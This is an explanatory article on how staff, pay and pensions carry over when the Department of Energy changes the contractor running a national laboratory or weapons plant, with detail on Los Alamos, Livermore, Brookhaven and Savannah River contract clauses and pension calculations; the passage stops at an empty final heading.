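# Workforce carryover when national laboratory management contracts change hands

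## How contractors run the national laboratories

The national laboratories of the United States Department of Energy (DOE) are research centres that outside organisations run for the federal government. DOE owns the land, buildings and equipment, sets the mission and funds the work. A company or university, called the operator, employs the staff and manages the daily work. DOE sometimes replaces one operator with another, which is called a changeover here. The new operator takes over the whole site on a fixed date, and most of the staff stay but change employer.

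*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service survey (Gallo 2026), listed sixteen DOE laboratories of this kind. They range from Ames in Iowa, which spent about $39 million of federal research money in fiscal 2024, to Sandia, which spent $4.6 billion. DOE uses the same arrangement at nuclear weapons plants such as Pantex in Texas and Y-12 in Tennessee. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, oversees those plants and the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

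The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), the government lacked the scientific and manufacturing expertise it needed, so the Army Corps of Engineers managed the project and relied on universities and companies for the science and manufacturing. Congress kept the model when it created the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, in 1946. Contractors of this type now employ about 100,000 people, compared with roughly 14,000 at DOE itself. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff, as Gallo points out, so an operator has more freedom than a government agency to compete for scientists.

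### The contract and the money

Contractors run the national laboratories under management-and-operating contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, defines such a contract in *17.601 Definition* (2026) as an agreement for the operation, maintenance or support of a research, development, special production or testing establishment. The government must own or control the establishment, and its work must serve wholly or principally the major programmes of the agency that signs the contract. The Department of Energy is the only agency that uses the form. It lists the circumstances that suit it, among them a need for "special protection covering the orderly transition of personnel and work" if the contractor changes. The form is therefore meant to accommodate occasional changes of operator, including the planned handover of staff.

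DOE reimburses the operator for costs that are allowable under the contract and generally carries the risk of an overrun. The operator uses a letter of credit to draw cash from federal accounts as it spends, without first sending invoices, according to *Inspector General's Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors' Costs Need Improvement* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors check the spending afterwards. The contracting officer, the federal official who administers the contract, decides whether a disputed cost was allowable, and DOE can try to recover it if it was not. DOE committed about $36.7 billion to 24 of these contracts in fiscal 2023.

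The operator's profit comes from a fee it can earn on top of its costs. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Further Strengthen Competition* (2023) distinguishes incentive fees, which follow a formula and objective targets, from award fees, which officials can set by judgement. Operators can also earn extra years on the contract by performing well. At a laboratory, officials must first decide whether any fee is appropriate, and a fixed fee may not exceed 75 per cent of what the same calculation would give at other sites.

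These fees are small compared with the laboratories' budgets. In DOE's 2017 competition for Los Alamos, the winning bidder could earn up to $50 million a year, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) put the value of the resulting contract at $2.5 billion a year, which makes the maximum fee about 2 per cent. Salaries are among the costs DOE reimburses, so DOE still funds the payroll when a new contractor becomes the employer.

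### Three kinds of employer

A national laboratory worker's legal employer may be a university, an established corporation or a company formed for one contract. The employer is a university at four of the sixteen laboratories on Gallo's list: Iowa State at Ames, the University of California at Lawrence Berkeley, Princeton at its plasma physics laboratory and Stanford at the SLAC accelerator. At Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, it is a nonprofit corporation, Battelle Memorial Institute. At the other eleven, it is a limited liability company.

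A single-contract company usually starts as a bidding team. For example, a university, an engineering firm and a nonprofit might form a company to make the offer. If it wins, the company signs with the Department of Energy (DOE) and becomes the employer of the laboratory's staff. DOE generally requires a subsidiary dedicated to the site, partly because operators handle sensitive information and partly to manage conflicts of interest. The four university-run laboratories are exceptions. The parent organisations guarantee the subsidiary's performance, and it may take outside work only as the contract allows.

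The operator's legal form matters most when the contract ends. A university that loses a laboratory still has a campus, other employees and a pension plan that covers them, whereas a single-contract company has no other work to offer its staff. Its parents continue their own businesses, but the staff worked for the company, not for them. The company is therefore poorly placed to compete with its successor for the laboratory's staff.

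### Los Alamos under three operators

Both a university and companies formed to hold a single contract have run Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in northern New Mexico. The University of California ran it alone from 1943. In December 2005, after a competition, DOE chose Los Alamos National Security as the operator. Guinnessy reported in *LANL has new boss* (2006) that the new company's members were the university, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. Bechtel was to handle daily management, and the university was to handle the science programmes.

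The university was thus both the outgoing contractor and a part owner of the incoming one, so descriptions of the changeover differed. UC Davis' *UC retains Los Alamos reins* presented it as a continuation of the university's management, while the energy secretary stressed that this was a new contract with a new team. The secretary's description was more accurate for the staff, who moved from the University of California's employment to that of a company it partly owned.

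The second operator ran Los Alamos for twelve years. In 2014 a barrel of radioactive waste that a subcontractor had packed badly burst inside DOE's underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and the repository shut for about three years. After this and other safety and management failures, NNSA declined to use options that could have extended the contract to 2026. It held another competition and awarded the contract on June 8, 2018 to Triad National Security, which took charge on November 1, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) announced. Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California own Triad in equal shares. They created it solely to run the laboratory, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Exchange Monitor's *Triad Takes Over at Los Alamos* described the switch to these nonprofit owners as the end of a decade-long experiment in running the laboratory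 for profit.

About 12,000 people worked at the site at the time, the vast majority of them for the operator. Some press reports expressed doubt that Triad could improve matters much, because one of its owners had also belonged to the outgoing team. That doubt is reasonable but limited to the parent organisations, and the workforce was a larger source of continuity.

### The first day of a new contract

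On June 1, 2006, the first day of the new contract, Michael Anastasio, who had previously run Livermore, wrote to the staff of Los Alamos as their new director. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NewsLetter* (2006) printed his message beside a list of the new management team and carried the new operator's name on its masthead. The lead story, about soot, covered a team of Los Alamos scientists who had just returned from a month of measuring air pollution in Mexico City. Their project did not depend on which company held the contract.

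When a management contract changes hands, the employer and the most senior managers generally change, while the site, equipment, mission and most of the staff stay. Most staff stay because the new contract usually requires the successor to offer them jobs. When NNSA (2024) announced a new operator for Pantex, it said that the successor had to offer jobs to the current employees it considered necessary, aside from "a handful of top managers".

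Benefit plans vary more from one changeover to the next. At Pantex the successor had to become the sponsor of the existing plans and so take legal responsibility for them. At Los Alamos in 2006 the staff were to leave the University of California's retirement plan for a private one. That February, the American Physical Society's newsletter reported that anxiety was high at the laboratory and that employees were still waiting for details of their pensions and benefits (APS 2006).

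A new contractor takes over after a transition period, which at Los Alamos ran from December 21, 2005 to May 31, 2006. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Integrated Project Execution Plan for Contract Transition* (2006) lists 913 activities in the successor's schedule and 707 in the university's. The successor settled pay, benefits and pension plans first, then gave every current employee a place in its proposed organisation chart, and began sending job offers to all of them on March 15. Its teams also inspected the facilities and reviewed each of the laboratory's procedures to decide whether to adopt it, reject it or keep it for later revision. NNSA, the university and the successor all wanted to disrupt the workforce as little as possible. The plan dates from five weeks before the takeover, so it shows what they intended but not how the staff fared.

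### Two kinds of pension

A change of employer can damage pensions more than any other benefit, and the damage depends on the type of pension. A defined-benefit pension promises a set income in retirement, usually calculated from pay, age and years of service. A defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), is an account whose value depends on contributions and investment returns. Suppose an employee retires after 25 years on a salary of $120,000. A defined-benefit plan that pays 2 per cent of final salary for each year of service gives 25 × 2% × $120,000, or $60,000 a year for life. If $10,000 goes into a defined-contribution plan each year instead, the account holds about $477,000 at the end with a 5 per cent return and about $365,000 with 3 per cent, and the employee bears that risk. If the employer changes after year 15, when the salary is $80,000, the money already in the account keeps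 growing, but the defined-benefit pension can shrink. If the old plan stops at year 15 and the successor opens an identical plan that counts only service from then on, the first pays 15 × 2% × $80,000 = $24,000 and the second 10 × 2% × $120,000 = $24,000. The employee gets $48,000 a year instead of $60,000 for the same career at the same site.

### Changeovers and extensions

Six changeovers supply most of the evidence on what happens to staff.

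| Successor took charge | Site | Change of operator |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2006 | Los Alamos | Los Alamos National Security replaced the University of California |
| 2007 | Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security replaced the University of California |
| 2014 | Y-12 and Pantex | Consolidated Nuclear Security took charge of both plants |
| November 1, 2018 | Los Alamos | Triad National Security replaced Los Alamos National Security |
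| November 1, 2024 | Pantex | PanTeXas Deterrence replaced Consolidated Nuclear Security |
| January 1, 2025 | Fermilab | Fermi Forward Discovery Group replaced Fermi Research Alliance |

At Livermore, as at Los Alamos, a consortium that included the University of California and Bechtel replaced the university. Bechtel also led Consolidated Nuclear Security. The 2024 changeover separated Pantex from Y-12, and Pantex (2024) confirmed the date on which PanTeXas Deterrence, a joint venture led by a subsidiary of BWX Technologies, assumed control. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago with about 2,100 staff, is the one site in the table without a weapons mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory* (2024) set a transition period of only ninety days.

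The existing contractor may stay in place even after the government holds a competition or announces a new winner. In the competition for Brookhaven, on Long Island, which DOE decided in 2015, the existing operator submitted the only offer and won. NNSA once announced that it had selected Nuclear Production One for the combined Y-12 and Pantex contract, but Consolidated Nuclear Security still held that contract in June 2024.

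DOE often keeps a laboratory's operator without holding a competition. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, DOE prefers open competition but decides case by case, weighing the operator's performance, the likely gains and the effect of a change. Pacific Northwest and SLAC have had their original operators since the 1960s. DOE estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million, and it conceded that new contractors had mostly not outperformed the old ones.

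UChicago Argonne, which operates Argonne National Laboratory outside Chicago, won the contract in a 2006 competition and earned extensions towards its last possible expiry date, September 30, 2026. In July 2026, DOE gave the company five more years from October 1 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*).

An extension can also keep a contractor in place while the government chooses the next one. In August 2026, NNSA used its final option to keep Savannah River Nuclear Solutions at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina until September 30, 2027. A competition for the next contract had opened in February. According to Bennet (2026), in *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*, DOE said the extension was meant to preserve workforce continuity during the competition.

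## Who is offered a job by the new operator

When DOE replaces the operator of a national laboratory, the new contract determines which employees receive a job offer. The successor must make an offer to everyone the contract covers. DOE calls this duty the "hiring preference", although it is stronger than an ordinary hiring preference, which means favouring some applicants over others.

Whether a particular worker gets an offer depends on the contract wording, which can differ from site to site. The Department of Energy's *Employee Compensation* (2017), a model clause on pay and benefits, leaves a blank for the definition of incumbent employees, with regular employees as the suggested default. The department's later model, *DOE-H-2001 Employee Compensation* (2025), is meant for several kinds of contract, including those under which the successor must employ "all or part" of the former workforce.

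### The conditions at Brookhaven

*Clause H.39* of the Brookhaven National Laboratory contract requires the new operator to offer a job to every incumbent employee who has a regular or term appointment, is in good standing and is doing work that the new contract covers, as long as funds are available.

A regular appointment has no set end date, while a term appointment runs for a fixed period of more than six months. A three-year research post is a term appointment, so the person in it gets an offer even if only a few months remain. The offer does not make the post permanent. Once term employees have served the maximum term, the laboratory may reappoint them only with tenure or, where appropriate, a continuing appointment.

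The clause does not define good standing. The term presumably excludes an employee whom the outgoing operator has suspended for misconduct, but less clear cases, such as an employee under investigation, could lead to disputes. Even after hiring employees in good standing, the successor may still dismiss them over their performance or conduct.

The condition about current work matters when DOE changes what the contract covers. Suppose the outgoing operator employs 50 people on a waste cleanup, and DOE gives the cleanup to a contractor other than the laboratory's new operator. The new operator would not have to offer those 50 people jobs, even though they work at the same site and for the same employer as their colleagues.

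A shortage of funds could affect far more people. DOE reimburses the payroll, so a large budget cut during a changeover could release the successor from having to make some job offers. The clause sets no minimum number of offers and no method for choosing who would not receive one.

Temporary staff, whose appointments last six months or less, have no hiring preference at Brookhaven. Fermilab's *Clause H.38* has almost the same wording as Brookhaven's, but it adds temporary employees to the people who must receive an offer. It defines seasonal and on-call workers separately and excludes them. A student who alternates terms at university with full-time work at Fermilab counts as temporary and would get an offer, but a summer intern would not. Fermilab's clause has already applied to a change of operator, whereas Brookhaven's operator kept its contract.

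### Managers whom the successor may replace

Key personnel are the senior managers whose posts the contract lists. Under the Brookhaven clause, the successor does not have to offer jobs to anyone who is among the outgoing operator's key personnel when DOE releases the solicitation inviting bids. The exclusion also applies to later changes of personnel, so a scientist whom the outgoing operator promotes into a listed post during the competition loses the hiring preference.

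The new operator may offer such a manager the same job, a different one or none. DOE makes this exception so that each operator can set up its own management structure. Without it, a competition would lose much of its purpose, because a new operator that had to keep all the old managers could change little about how the site is run.

NNSA's 2026 solicitation for the Savannah River Site excludes more managers from the job-offer requirement. *Section J, Appendix S, Human Resources* does not require the successor to make offers to key personnel or to the managers who report directly to them. If a contract lists ten key posts and each holder supervises six managers, the exclusion grows from 10 people to 70.

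The new operator can choose its key managers freely before it takes over, but it then has a strong financial reason to keep them. Under NNSA's *Part I*, which contains the main terms of the same solicitation, an operator that removes a key manager within three years without the contracting officer's approval generally forfeits three years of reimbursable salary for that post.

### The Savannah River timetable

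The next Savannah River contract could last just over 20 years and cost an estimated $61.5 billion, according to NNSA (2026). Until the award, bidders may meet the current operator's employees only away from the site and outside working hours, under NNSA's *Instructions Conditions and Notices to Offeror*.

After the award, the contracting officer issues a notice to proceed, which starts a four-month transition period. The table gives the deadlines that affect staffing. As an example, it assumes that the successor takes over on October 1, 2027, the day after the current operator's final option ends.

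| Deadline | What happens | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The contracting officer starts the transition period | June 1, 2027 |
| Day 10 | The successor submits its transition plan and proposed pay for key personnel | June 11 |
| Day 30 | The successor submits its staffing plan | July 1 |
| Day 45 | The successor submits its proposed benefit plans for approval | July 16 |
| Day 90 | The successor has made its written job offers | August 30 |
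| Day 120 | The successor submits a plan for other personnel policies that affect costs | September 29 |
| End of four months | The successor takes charge of the site | October 1 |

The successor prepares a staffing plan before making offers because it must first decide which positions it needs. In the plan, it assesses the current workforce, proposes the right size and mix of skills, estimates how many people will receive offers, and explains how it will retain staff. The contracting officer may approve changes to these steps if they would improve the transition.

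Each offer must be in writing and include a summary of the benefits. It must be for the employee's existing position at the same base pay, or for a different position with pay appropriate to it. Appendix S sets no earlier date for notifying individual employees, so some might not know whether they will be hired until the offer arrives. If the new operator used all 90 days in the example, employees would have 32 days to decide before it took over.

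NNSA's *Contract Competition Home Page* lists two amendments to the solicitation by April 30, 2026, neither of which included a revised Appendix S.

### What an offer guarantees

At Savannah River, incumbent employees have a right of first refusal. The successor must first offer each position it considers necessary, other than the excluded management posts, to a qualified incumbent. Brookhaven's hiring preference depends instead on the person. If the outgoing operator has 100 technicians in good standing and the successor decides it needs only 90, it must make 90 offers under the Savannah River terms, but 100 under the Brookhaven clause if it has the funds.

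President Biden tried to establish a similar right across ordinary federal service contracts. Executive Order 14055, of November 2021, would have given qualified workers who would otherwise lose their jobs when a contract expired first refusal of jobs with the next contractor. The Department of Labor published detailed rules in December 2023, but the order applied only to solicitations issued after the council responsible for federal purchasing regulations adopted its own version, which it never did. The rules therefore never took effect in practice, according to the Department of Labor's *Nondisplacement of Qualified Workers Under Service Contracts* (2025).

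President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the Department of Labor rescinded its rules on December 22. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Underpinning SCA Contractors’ Right of First Refusal Rescinded* predicted that officials would start removing the requirement from existing contracts. The Department of Labor knew of no solicitation that had included the requirement, so there may have been nothing to remove. In 2019, Trump had rescinded a similar order issued by President Obama.

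DOE's arrangement did not depend on either order. NNSA included the right of first refusal in its Savannah River solicitation, issued two months after the Department of Labor rescinded its rules. But because the duty comes from individual contracts, DOE can narrow it in any new solicitation. The successor makes this promise to the government, which does not settle whether a worker could enforce it in court.

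Under DOE's clauses, employees need individual job offers from the successor. An automatic transfer by law would instead protect staff by moving every employment contract to the successor on the day of the changeover, without anyone making or accepting an offer. DOE's clauses come close to this for some other agreements. Under NNSA's Savannah River terms, the successor takes on the outgoing operator's subcontracts and union agreements unless the two companies and the contracting officer agree otherwise.

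An employee can refuse the offer but cannot keep the old job by doing so. In the 2006 transition plan for Los Alamos, NNSA assigned the University of California to terminate all the laboratory's employees from the university's payroll, whether or not they had chosen to join the new company.

Refusing an offer may also mean leaving without severance pay. The Savannah River terms rule out severance at the end of the new contract for anyone who receives an offer from the next operator and for anyone who resigns. Key personnel cannot receive it either, even though the next operator need not offer them jobs. Managers who report to key personnel, however, could still qualify if they received no offer.

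### Five borderline employees

The Brookhaven clause does not mention postdocs, so their eligibility depends on the length of their appointment. A three-year appointment with the outgoing operator counts as a term appointment because it is longer than six months, so a postdoc two years into one gets an offer if the other conditions are met. If the appointment expired a week before the changeover, there would be no job to carry over. At Savannah River, the postdoc would need to be qualified for a position that the successor wanted to keep. A postdoc employed by a university elsewhere has no claim under either set of terms, even if all the work takes place at the site.

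A division leader's right to a job offer depends on the management chart. Brookhaven's new operator must offer a job to a division leader whose post is not on the list of key personnel. At Savannah River, the same person would lose that right by reporting directly to someone on the list. If two leaders had similar duties but only one had an extra manager in between, only that one could be entitled to an offer under the contract, though the new operator may well want to keep both.

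A guard who works for a security subcontractor is not an employee of the outgoing operator and has no hiring preference, but the guard's job may still be safe. At Savannah River, the subcontract would normally pass to the successor, and the guard would keep the same employer. The job would be at risk later if the successor ended the subcontract or gave it to another firm.

A guard who then lost the job might benefit from a separate federal scheme, which DOE also calls a hiring preference. DOE's *Workforce restructuring and displaced employee hiring preference* (2024) covers eligible employees of contractors and subcontractors who lose their jobs at defence nuclear facilities. They must be qualified for an available vacancy, and DOE's regulation requires contractors to give them preference only "to the extent practicable". Unlike the changeover duty, which is meant to prevent layoffs, this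 scheme helps people compete for vacancies after they have been laid off.

The least certain case is a worker on medical leave. Brookhaven's clause covers employees who are "engaged in performance of work" on the day the successor takes responsibility. This more plausibly refers to the job a person holds than to whether they are working that day, since the condition is about whether the work falls within the contract, and a literal reading would exclude even people on holiday. But the clause does not mention leave and, read literally, could exclude someone in hospital, so the worker would be wise to get written confirmation. Savannah River's terms carry less risk because they define incumbent employees as the outgoing operator's employees in good standing on the day before the changeover, and do not require them to be at work.

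A manager on loan from the operator's parent company is still the parent's employee, so the hiring preference does not apply, and the manager would ordinarily return to the parent when the contract ended. At Savannah River, a manager on loan cannot hold a key post, because key personnel must be employees of the operator itself. A manager who left the parent to take such a post would become the operator's employee but would still have no right to an offer from the next operator. Senior managers who make this move need an agreement with the parent if they want a job to return to.

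### New managers at Los Alamos in 2006

When Los Alamos National Security replaced the University of California, it selected 20 officials to lead Los Alamos, 16 of them from outside the laboratory, as Tseng reported in *Los Alamos team continues transition* (2006). The company had chosen them before it won the contract and named them in its bid. However, a company spokesman said that all current staff would have the opportunity to join at the same salary, although some might do different jobs.

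Sixteen of the 20 leaders were new to the laboratory, but this does not show how many of the previous managers lost their jobs, since some could have accepted lower posts, retired or returned to the university.

Replacing the top managers created uncertainty about the positions below them. C. H. Keilers wrote weekly reports on Los Alamos for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that oversees safety at DOE's nuclear weapons sites. By May 5, 26 days before the university's contract ended, the top managers and the basic structure were clear. But Keilers (2006), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending May 5, 2006*, found it less clear which mid-level positions were most important, who would fill them and what qualifications those people had. The company had also not yet demonstrated that it was ready to control the laboratory's day-to-day operations.

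Part of the difficulty came from the offer process. Employees had until May 15 to reply, so the company could not be certain who its middle managers would be until about two weeks before it took charge. Middle managers matter for safety because they turn senior managers' decisions into instructions for the people who handle nuclear material.

Keilers also saw reasons for confidence, because DOE often changed contractors safely and the incoming managers had extensive experience at other sites. But DOE had never replaced the operator of Los Alamos, probably its most complex site, and few of the new senior managers had directly controlled operations there. The report is evidence of a risk before the changeover, but it doesn't show that an accident followed.

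A successor can reduce this risk by sending offers early, starting with the middle managers it most needs. Los Alamos National Security began sending its offers eleven weeks before it took over and still had important posts to settle in May. At Savannah River, a successor that waited until the 90-day deadline would have only about a month to collect replies and fill any vacancies.

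## When pay and benefits count as equivalent

A job offer from the successor protects an employee's income only if the new pay and benefits are close to the old ones. DOE contracts have used three standards for how close they must be.

| Standard | What the successor must provide | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent base pay | Base pay equivalent to what the outgoing operator paid, for at least the first year | DOE's model clause names no judge for this standard |
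| Comparable benefits | A total benefits package comparable to the old one | The contracting officer, at his or her sole discretion |
| Substantially equivalent compensation | Pay and benefits that, taken together, are close to the old package | The contracting officer, at his or her sole discretion |

Base pay is the easiest to check because it is a single number. An employee who earned $120,000 under the outgoing operator can compare that with the salary in the offer letter. The standard does not cover bonuses or overtime, and the guarantee may end after a year.

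The other two standards apply to a whole package, so the successor can offset a worse benefit with a better one. Neither sets a numerical limit on how far the new package may fall short. "Substantially equivalent" sounds stricter than "comparable", but the contracting officer's judgement probably matters more than the wording. The officer's agency pays for the benefits and wants to control costs, but it also needs the staff to stay.

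### DOE's model clauses

The promises of equivalent base pay and comparable benefits appear in the Department of Energy's *DOE-H-1002 Employee Compensation* (2013), a model clause for contracts in which a successor takes over an existing workforce. DOE kept both in its 2017 version but removed them in May 2025.

| Term | 2013 | 2017 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent base pay for at least the first year | Yes | Yes | No |
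| Comparable total benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market-based package for new hires | Yes | Yes | No |
| Studies comparing the value of benefits with other employers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incumbent employees stay in their pension plans or comparable ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service credit and leave balances carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2017 changes mostly gave operators more freedom. The Department of Energy's (DOE's) revised terms let an operator change benefits without prior approval if the change did not raise costs or conflict with DOE policy. An operator could also award ordinary pay rises without advance review if the total did not exceed the average in a national salary survey. In 2025, DOE began requiring prior approval only for benefit changes that increase its long-term liabilities, such as pensions, and provided for annual audits of compensation costs.

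It is unclear whether the Department of Energy (DOE) moved the two promises to another clause or dropped them from its standard terms. DOE's 2025 text uses "Incumbent Employees" without defining it, which suggests that another part of the contract defines it. That part could also cover pay.

Individual contracts can still include these protections, as NNSA's Savannah River terms do for base pay. The Department of Energy's *Section J, Appendix S* also requires the successor to include a study of the value of its benefits with the plans it submits for approval. But an employee under a contract that followed only the 2025 model clause would have no promise of equivalent pay.

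### The 2006 decision at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Security had to meet the strictest of the three standards when it replaced the University of California. Its December 2005 contract, available online as the Department of Energy's *LANS Contract DE-AC52-06NA25396* (2017), required it to give transferring employees a total package "substantially equivalent" to the university's as of June 1, 2006.

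The contract also protected some items individually, so the company could not reduce any of them and make up for it with a better health plan. The company had to keep base salaries, carry over service credit and balances of vacation and sick leave, and use the age factors of the University of California Retirement Plan (UCRP). An age factor is the percentage of pay that a member earns as pension for each year of service, and it rises with the member's retirement age.

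The company posted its proposed benefits online on February 14, 2006, and explained them at public meetings in Los Alamos, Santa Fe and Española, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2006). Employees, retirees and local residents could comment on index cards at the meetings or by e-mail until February 24, and NNSA planned to decide by March 7.

NNSA received more than 1,300 comments, about 600 of them on whether the packages were equivalent. It said it considered those 600, the company's materials and its own analysis, and found the proposal substantially equivalent. By then the company had made several changes that employees had suggested, as Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in its staff newsletter. The comments could therefore influence the result, but employees had no vote and only ten days to study a plan that would determine their retirement income.

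The company could not send its March job offers until NNSA had made this finding. The university prepared a guide comparing its benefits with the two packages on offer. From mid-March, the laboratory coordinated almost all hiring, promotions and other pay changes with the company, so that each person would transfer with the right job and salary.

### The two packages at Los Alamos

Employees who transferred could choose between Total Compensation Package 1 (TCP1), which continued a defined-benefit pension, and Total Compensation Package 2 (TCP2), which relied on a 401(k). To join TCP1, a university employee had to be an active member of the university's pension plan (UCRP), or eligible to become one, and could not retire before transferring or leave their earned pension in that plan.

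The TCP1 pension equals years of service times an age factor times average monthly base pay over the employee's best 36 consecutive months. Los Alamos National Security's *LANS Defined Benefit Pension Plan* (2006) gives the age factors, which rise from 1.1 per cent at age 50 to 2.5 per cent at 60. For most members, the plan first subtracts $133 from average monthly pay to account for Social Security. An employee who retires at 60 with 20 years of service and average pay of $4,133 a month therefore receives 20 × 2.5% × $4,000, or $2,000 a month for life, plus a supplement of $66.50 a month until age 65.

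The age factors make the last years before 60 especially valuable. Leaving aside the $133 deduction, an employee who retires at 58 after 25 years gets 25 × 2.22%, or 55.5 per cent of average pay. Working until 60 raises this to 27 × 2.5%, or 67.5 per cent. On average pay of $100,000, those two years add $12,000 to the annual pension, of which $5,000 comes from the extra service and $7,000 from the higher age factor on the first 25 years. A successor that offered lower age factors could have cost long-serving employees a great deal just before they retired.

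Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Total Compensation Package 2 (TCP2)* had no defined-benefit pension. The company matched an employee's own 401(k) contributions, up to 6 per cent of pay. It also contributed 3.5 per cent of pay for employees with less than 10 years of service, 4.5 per cent for those with 10 to 19 years and 5.5 per cent for those with 20 or more. Years with the university counted as service. An employee who earned $100,000, had 12 years of service and saved at least 6 per cent would receive $10,500 a year in company contributions.

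The current operator, Triad, still pays these three rates on top of a match, but its staff reach the highest rate after 10 years instead of 20, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The packages also differed in who bore the risk. TCP1 members did not have to contribute at first, although the company reserved the right to require it, and their pensions rose with the cost of living. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Benefits @ LANL* reported an increase of 2 per cent in July 2008, when the relevant measure of inflation was 2.4 per cent. TCP2 members owned the company's contributions immediately but depended on investment returns. The choice also affected when people retired, since someone could start drawing a university pension and then take a job with TCP2.

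### What a private pension could not copy

UCRP is a public pension plan, but TCP1 had to follow the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on private-sector pensions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *TCP1 FAQs* says that ERISA kept the company from reproducing some UCRP provisions, but does not list them.

The clearest example is the income a surviving spouse receives when an employee dies before being old enough to retire. UCRP guaranteed 25 per cent of final salary, while TCP1 provided the 50 per cent survivor benefit that ERISA requires. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *TCP1 Defined Benefit Pension Plan* presents the TCP1 benefit as an advantage.

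For many families it was probably a loss, because under ERISA the 50 per cent normally applies to the pension the employee has earned, not to salary. Even at the highest age factor, an employee with 10 years of service has earned a pension of 25 per cent of pay, so the spouse would get about 12.5 per cent of pay. Half the pension doesn't reach a quarter of salary until the employee has 20 years of service.

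UCRP's capital accumulation accounts, separate balances that some members held in addition to their pensions, also did not move to the new plan. Members kept their balances, which UCRP continued to pay.

Other differences favoured TCP1. The company removed UCRP's penalty for starting a pension on a date other than July 1, and federal pension insurance covered TCP1. NNSA could therefore find the packages equivalent overall even though the pensions differed, but an individual employee could still be worse off.

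### How DOE measures the value of benefits

According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2008), an actuarial firm conducts a benefit-value study by comparing the value of an operator's benefits with the value of those offered by at least 15 similar organisations. No more than a fifth of these organisations may be DOE contractors. If the operator's package is worth more than 105 per cent of the group's average, DOE may require a plan to bring it down. A separate study compares the cost of the benefits.

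In such a study for the Sandia contract, actuaries follow the Department of Energy's *Section J, Appendix A, Chapter III* and count retirement plans, health, disability and death benefits, and paid time off. The operator may leave out a defined-benefit pension that no longer accepts new members, so a laboratory can keep paying for a generous old pension without exceeding the limit.

Suppose the comparison group's benefits are worth an average of $30,000 per employee. The limit is 105 per cent of that, or $31,500. The operator provides retirement benefits worth $12,000, health benefits worth $13,000, and time off and other benefits worth $8,000. The total is $33,000, or 110 per cent of the average, so the operator has to cut $1,500, which it could take from any benefit. If the other employers reduced their benefits to an average of $28,000, the limit would fall to $29,400, and the operator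 would have to cut $3,600 from the same $33,000 package.

The 105 per cent limit has not always led to cuts. *The Effect of DOE Policy 350.1 on Representation and Morale*, a paper by the Metal Trades Department, a federation of unions, describes it as an explicit limit on what DOE will reimburse. But GAO found in 2008 that some contractors exceeded it and had no plan to get back within it. In 2006, for example, Y-12's benefits were 2.7 per cent above DOE's threshold, according to an NNSA performance evaluation, *FY2006 Y 12 PER*, and its operator had neither proposed a correction nor justified the excess.

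ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 2* reported that DOE had put enforcement of the limit on hold during the long competition for the combined Y-12 and Pantex contract. The limit took effect after Consolidated Nuclear Security won, and the company cut benefits to about 4 or 5 per cent above the average of 27 other employers. Employees may therefore blame a new operator for a cut that DOE had postponed, even though the limit also applied to the old operator.

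### Livermore's leaner terms in 2007

Livermore changed contractors a year after Los Alamos and used the same two types of package. Livermore's staff newspaper, *Newsline* (2007), summarised NNSA's requirements for them. TCP1, the pension package, had to be "substantially equivalent in the aggregate" to the university's compensation. TCP2, the 401(k) package, could be worth no more than 105 per cent of the average at comparison companies approved by DOE.

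The company proposed a TCP1 pension based on 2.5 to 3 per cent of average pay over the best three years, with cost-of-living increases and a deduction for Social Security. Members could also save in a 401(k), but without a company match. In TCP2, the company would match contributions up to 6 per cent of pay and add a contribution that depended on service. Both packages offered the same paid time off and the same health insurance for current employees. Staff saw the proposals on June 21 and had until noon on June 28 to comment, an even shorter period than at Los Alamos.

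Hoffman (2007) reported in *Lab staff face leaner retirement* that Livermore's 401(k) package offered retirement benefits about 20 per cent lower than the university's. The reduction was larger than at Los Alamos, partly because several companies in the comparison group had cut their benefits in the meantime. One employee complained that Livermore could now offer only 93 per cent of what Los Alamos did.

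Livermore's access to Kaiser, a low-cost health provider, also reduced the retirement benefits it could offer. Consultants gave the Kaiser plans a high value because the plans delivered more care for the same money. In the example above, raising the value of the health plan from $13,000 to $14,000 would force the operator to cut another $1,000 elsewhere. An employee who rarely needed a doctor would lose retirement income and gain little from the health plan.

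An anonymous commenter on a blog that reposted Hoffman's article claimed that TCP1 members would have to pay 5 per cent of their salary into the pension. *Newsline*'s summary of the proposal mentions no such contribution, so the claim is unconfirmed.

George Miller, who led the new company, warned NNSA that the leaner terms would make many more employees consider retiring or leaving. Miller had an interest in getting a larger benefits budget, but the company also had to keep the laboratory running with whoever stayed.

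### Equal on average, unequal for individuals

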